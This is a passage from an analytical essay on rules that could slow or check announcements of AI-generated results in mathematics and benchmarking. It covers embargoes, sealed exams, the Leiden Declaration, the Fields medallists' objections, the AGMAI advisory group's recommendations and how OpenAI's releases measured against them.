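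On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledged in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that it had written its rules when formal proof checking was far less developed. It still kept the principles that a solution must be correct and must win the broad acceptance that comes from people understanding it.

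## Rules that slow or check announcements

The Clay Institute can take two years to assess a claimed Navier–Stokes solution because it can withhold the prize. Most people who want AI developers to check their results more carefully have less leverage, but they can still try to change how much a developer gains by announcing first, how much it loses from a mistake, how quickly somebody can check the result, or what rivals know about each other. These factors correspond roughly to *s*, *L*, *μ* and *λ*, respectively, in the earlier model of when to publish.

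| Rule | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo or joint release | Takes away the gain from publishing a day earlier | Somebody who never agreed to it publishes first |
| Protection for scooped authors | Raises the reward for second place | Newspapers don't follow journal policies |
| Penalties for mistakes | Raise the cost of an error | Companies stop admitting errors |
| Sealed exam | Stops developers choosing their best score | Developers with weak models stay away |
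| Independent scoring before launch | Speeds up outside checking | The developer changes the model afterwards |
| Confidential, dated deposit | Protects priority without alerting rivals | The contents leak |

### Embargoes and joint releases

Under an embargo, a close rival no longer gives a developer a reason to skip its checks. In the earlier example, a developer with a very close rival published at once and was wrong 20% of the time. If both developers agreed to wait a week and kept checking, about 3% of their published results would be wrong. If they waited two weeks, about 0.4% would be wrong.

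An embargo agreement between two developers is weakest just before it ends. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place 5, and a joint release 7.5 to each side. A developer that breaks the embargo on the last evening has finished nearly all its checking and still gains 2.5 if its result is correct. Its rival can anticipate this and publish the evening before, and the same reasoning can push publication earlier day by day until the agreement fails, as in the race to adopt a new technology that Fudenberg and Tirole described. To prevent this, the parties need a penalty for breaking the embargo that exceeds the gain, or everyone has to treat them as tied regardless of who publishes first.

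A workable embargo also needs a written list of who has agreed, an exact time with a time zone, and a rule for what happens if an outsider publishes first. The organisers of the 2025 informatics Olympiad specified the time to the minute, and OpenAI waited until two days after that to announce. That is encouraging, but the organisers could offer official approval in return, which nobody could do in the Navier–Stokes case.

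A trusted third party could hold sealed results from several developers and tell two of them if they had solved the same problem. An embargo on both results would have to start automatically at that moment, because news of the match would otherwise make both developers hurry to announce. Embargoes are easier to defend for theorems than for commercial models, because rivals that coordinate product launch dates may break competition law.

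### Credit for coming second

Since 2018 the journal *PLOS Biology* has considered papers from scientists who submit within six months of being scooped. Hill and Stein's protein data suggest that such policies could matter a good deal, because about four-fifths of the citations lost by coming second seem to depend on which journal publishes the second paper. The data cover races only up to 2017, so they can't show whether the policy worked. A simulation by Tiokhin and colleagues also supports such policies, since a larger reward for second place made the simulated research more reliable.

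Journal policies that protect scooped authors would have less effect on AI developers, which announce results on their own websites and seek newspaper coverage. A journal with such a policy also has to verify that the authors reached the result independently, which is harder now that a model can rewrite someone else's proof in a few hours.

A developer could establish the date of a result without revealing it, as structural biologists do with the Protein Data Bank. It could publish a digital fingerprint of its Lean file on the day the proof compiles, then spend three weeks on the paper. If a rival announced in the meantime, the developer could release the file and anyone could confirm the date. The public notice should not name the problem, because that may prompt rivals to rush out their own results. A fingerprint would also give a company no reason to wait if it mostly wants the first headline.

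Larger penalties for mistakes would also encourage checking, as they did in the earlier example. But a penalty only works if somebody finds the error, and it can discourage honest corrections. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers within a day, and a rule that punished every retraction would have given it a reason to delay withdrawing them.

### Sealed exams and outside scoring

The most detailed proposal for benchmark scores is in *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026). A committee would collect difficult tasks through a public call, encrypt them, and publish a fingerprint of the encrypted file so that any later change could be detected. Developers would submit a finished model, or commit to a fixed version on their own servers, before learning what kinds of task to expect. The organisers would decide in advance how to handle crashes and repeated attempts, then run every entry with the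 same software and limits. Afterwards they would publish the scores, the tasks and the code.

This would prevent most of the choices that make a developer's model look better in a launch chart. A developer couldn't enter 27 variants and report the best, or give its own model 64 attempts and a rival's model one. In support of fresh questions, Cruz and Aji cite Zhang and colleagues, who wrote new school mathematics problems in 2024 to match a popular benchmark and found that accuracy fell by up to 13% for some models.

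Their other example supports their case less clearly. After Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions from the same benchmark, Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two had made the same number before. Public benchmarks contain mistakes like these even after years of use, and hardly anyone would have seen the tasks in a sealed exam, so mistakes in them could go unnoticed. The proposed remedy is to disclose any scoring bug, fix it and rerun every entry, which seems right but could change the winner after the press has reported the result.

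Luck would also affect the scores. Two equally good models, each with a 50% chance of solving each of 200 unrelated tasks, would finish about 4 percentage points apart on average. With closed models, the sealed questions would also have to pass through the developer's own servers, where outsiders can't easily confirm which version of the model answers them. The AI contest that the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence planned for August 2026 came fairly close to this design, but each company ran its own model.

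An occasional exam also can't keep up with several launches a month. Independent scoring before launch fits that schedule better. A developer gives an outside tester the final version a few days early and promises to let the tester publish the result, whatever it is. Most benchmarks take hours or days to run, so this would delay a launch much less than a serious safety test would.

The version of OpenAI's o3 that ARC Prize tested was not the one that OpenAI later sold. A tester therefore needs proof that the tested version is the one on sale, such as the written confirmation that Arena now requires for early listings. It also needs to be able to publish a bad score without losing access to the next model. Embedded assessors might eventually do this work, although their current agreements are about safety.

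### The Leiden Declaration

In 2026, mathematicians went further than benchmark designers by trying to set rules for a whole field. About 60 people had met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss automated mathematics. Sixteen of them and their colleagues then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It came out on 2 June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union.

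Alper and colleagues object to results that appear in press releases or blog posts "on market timelines", often without a paper, before other mathematicians can evaluate them. They argue that this encourages companies to overstate what their tools did and to undervalue the human work that made the results possible. They ask authors to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for the proofs and citations, and admit in print when they can't trace where an idea came from. They say press releases may accompany a peer-reviewed paper but shouldn't replace it.

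Peer review is a slow check, and AI has made it slower. Sloman (2026) reported in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that journal editors were already receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. If developers obeyed the rule and sent journals several hundred papers at once, the queue would get longer for everyone. profbachman complained in *The Leiden Declaration* that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values.

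The Declaration also gives companies little reason to comply. It acknowledges that mathematicians have no formal role in corporate decisions, and directs most of its recommendations at mathematicians, professional societies and governments. More than 2,000 people could have signed it by September without changing what OpenAI did that month.

### The Fields medallists and their critics

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a shorter and angrier declaration. They wrote that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned", because mathematicians want understanding and the companies want solved problems. Howlett noted in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that one signatory, Terence Tao, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months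 earlier.

On timing, the medallists complained that companies rushed to announce solutions, which left no time to write them up properly, identify the new methods or cite earlier work. A faster proof checker wouldn't help with any of these tasks.

The declaration was itself rushed. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation, and Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, pointed out the irony. Pachter's point is fair, but the medallists had a decent reason to hurry. The Leiden group consulted widely for eight months, and its text described the technology as of May, before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model existed.

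More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, had not, and he explained why in a post the next day. He evidently wasn't against advising the companies, because four days later he joined a group that advises them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his reply, one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He says a formally verified proof from a machine would be another such tool, and groups of people could work out later which parts were worth understanding. He also says it would be a discovery if famous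 problems turned out to be easy for computers.

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about understanding, but it doesn't address the one about haste. Mathematicians can use a theorem they don't understand and still want the announcement to cite the right people. A company can also wait a week to publish a machine's proof without losing any of the benefits Nguyen describes.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, had more sympathy for the medallists' aims but thought they had blamed the wrong people, or at least too few people. Universities hire and promote mathematicians by counting papers, so he found it odd for the profession to object when machines become very good at producing them. He wanted the medallists to use their standing to change those incentives.

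### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI responded to the medallists by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced the group's nine members on 21 September. The members, who include Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group.

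Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, admitted that companies could ignore the group or use its advice for publicity. He joined mainly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about bad practice if they refused to explain how to do better. Jérôme Buzzi, another mathematician, replied that the companies could easily have hired academics to teach them the norms if they had cared. Buzzi has a point, but companies can ignore an employee's advice more easily than advice that everyone can read.

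The group had an urgent case to consider from the day it launched, when OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. OpenAI gave no details, so mathematicians did not know which of their problems had been solved.

The group asked for comments and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared eight days later. Its recommendations had the support of "a clear plurality" of respondents. A plurality can be less than half, and people who reply probably have stronger opinions than those who don't, so the support is real but hard to measure.

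Before any of its detailed advice, AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they carry on anyway, it wants them to release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible, and to help pay for the work of understanding them, while leaving mathematicians to direct that work. When a mathematician fully understands a proof, the usual customs apply: post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks. For a proof that nobody yet understands, the group recommends the following:

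1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever had them first, even if the model found them independently. Have a model rewrite the proof as a readable paper.
2. Put the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of changes, and don't use the release as marketing.
3. Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated computing cost.
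4. Formalize the proof as far as possible, in a form that lets others compare the formal statement with the intended one. If formalization would take too long, state clearly what is missing.
5. Explain how the company came to use AI on the problem. For a large release, also explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve.
6. Fund the later human work through existing nonprofit institutions, which should decide who gets the money.

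None of these sets a waiting period. The group wants companies to do more before they publish but still publish soon, so the extra work must be fast. Models speed up some of it. In the earlier example, a developer that checked for 19 hours overlooked most of the missing credits. If a model could search for missing credits as quickly as Lean catches errors, the developer would find about 91% of them. AGMAI concedes that current models may not reach a mathematician's standard of attribution, so the improvement would be smaller.

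### The harm done by withholding results

Stopping the tests, as requested, would end most of these problems at once, but companies are less likely to accept this recommendation than any of the others. OpenAI answered in October that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop and release them responsibly. That explains why it tests the models, but not why it needs unsolved problems to do so. The First Proof organisers had shown in February that mathematicians could test models on questions whose answers they had found but not yet published.

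However, keeping a result secret once it exists also does harm. OpenAI published its results fifteen days after announcing that it had solved more than 100 problems. If one person was working full time on each of 100 such problems, together they spent up to four years of work on questions that a computer had already answered. Some of that work was surely worthwhile anyway, since an independent proof can teach people something, but a doctoral student would rather know that the problem has been solved.

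In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) makes the broader case for publication. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them to do many new things, some practical. The Association for Human Mathematics had protested that nobody asked for the work, and Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent Hardy pages of strange identities. Aaronson still wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better.

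The two positions are compatible, because a company can either leave a problem alone or solve it and publish promptly, and both are better than announcing that a secret solution exists. The mathematician Capucci (2026) highlighted a third option from the recommendations, which say that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. This would reduce the companies' advantage, though it would probably start many smaller races among mathematicians.

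### What OpenAI did with the advice

OpenAI released its 372 groups of results on 6 October, a week after the recommendations, which it said it had drawn on. The comparison below also uses an outside review from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

| Recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Said it would continue |
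| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Published papers with incomplete citations, and promised to improve later ones |
| Use an independent repository | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was looking at community-hosted alternatives |
| Publish the model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Gave prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results and an average for computing effort, and called the model only an "internal frontier model" |
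| Formalize, or state what is missing | Provided complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results by 10 October |
| Report failures and how it chose the problems | Reported how many problems it had attempted |
| Let nonprofits distribute funding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

The missing prompts are the hardest omission to excuse. According to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from a single prompt, so publishing the prompts would have taken almost no work. Citations and exposition take longer, and OpenAI could reasonably say that a week wasn't enough for 722 manuscripts, but it could also have released fifty good papers first.

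The number of attempts was the most useful disclosure, but it is hard to interpret without the information about difficulty that AGMAI asked for. Leech and colleagues contrast the success rate of about 9% with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Without knowing how the two lists of problems differed, a reader can't tell whether the model did worse or the problems were harder.

On 26 October OpenAI tried a different procedure for three more results, in harmonic analysis, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts would have to turn into understanding. The company asked outside specialists to act as "shepherds", who would each organise a group to study a result and advise on how to release it. The specialists recommended three different approaches.

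*OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not seek academic credit for its internal models' discoveries. OpenAI put some of the material on GitHub at once. The physics group held back the model's output and wrote its own account of the result, and this became the Yang–Mills review that frustrated other researchers until late November.

Shepherds are an improvement in one respect, because they often come from the field whose work the model used and are well placed to notice a missing citation or a weak theorem, as the Yang–Mills committee did. But the company still made its public announcement before the shepherds had finished, and it got its headlines on the first day. A company loses little by giving up academic credit if it mainly wants customers and investors to hear about its models.

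The procedure also moves the race for priority to follow-up results, because a specialist who sees a proof a month early can start on the next theorem before everyone else. OpenAI acknowledged that choosing the first shepherds "creates asymmetry of information", and Pearl compared the arrangement, taken to extremes, to the *Mad Max* villain who hands out water to his thirsty subjects. Letting a company choose the shepherds is also hard to reconcile with the advisory group's principle that companies shouldn't direct the work of understanding. An outside body could choose them instead, and the shepherds could agree not to publish follow-up results until the proof is public.

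Anthropic's release of the Riemann proof in November followed some of the recommendations much better than others. Outsiders could confirm the theorem in a day, but there was no paper to explain the argument or how it drew on earlier work. A developer with limited time evidently finds it easier to produce a proof that a computer can check than to explain it to readers, and a rule that counted only formal proofs would make this imbalance worse.

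### Rewarding something other than the first proof

Academic departments can't control when OpenAI publishes, but they can decide how much to value being first. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed this and related questions at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the profession stop placing most of the value on the first proof of a result, especially when an AI tool can produce it with little work.

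The summit's participants want departments to give credit for independent proofs and serious partial progress even if an AI result overlaps with them. This would help a student whose thesis problem appeared in OpenAI's October release. They also want hiring committees to reward people who turn a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. During the transition, departments might also accept job applications without future research plans, presumably because a model could solve the planned problems before the applicant starts.

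Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, had made a similar argument on 5 October. They want the profession to give up its "ownership culture", which centres on priority and publication records, and to judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examination. These are hard to produce with a model at short notice, though they also favour people who speak confidently and fluently.

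One of the summit's proposals would directly reduce the reward for being first. Authors who use a theorem would cite the account that helps readers most, even if it isn't the first. A rushed, unreadable proof would lose citations to a better explanation, so its authors would have a reason to take more time. But the people who had the original idea could lose citations too. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would gain little from a clear account of the Navier–Stokes proof if everyone cited only that account, so authors would still need to cite their papers separately.
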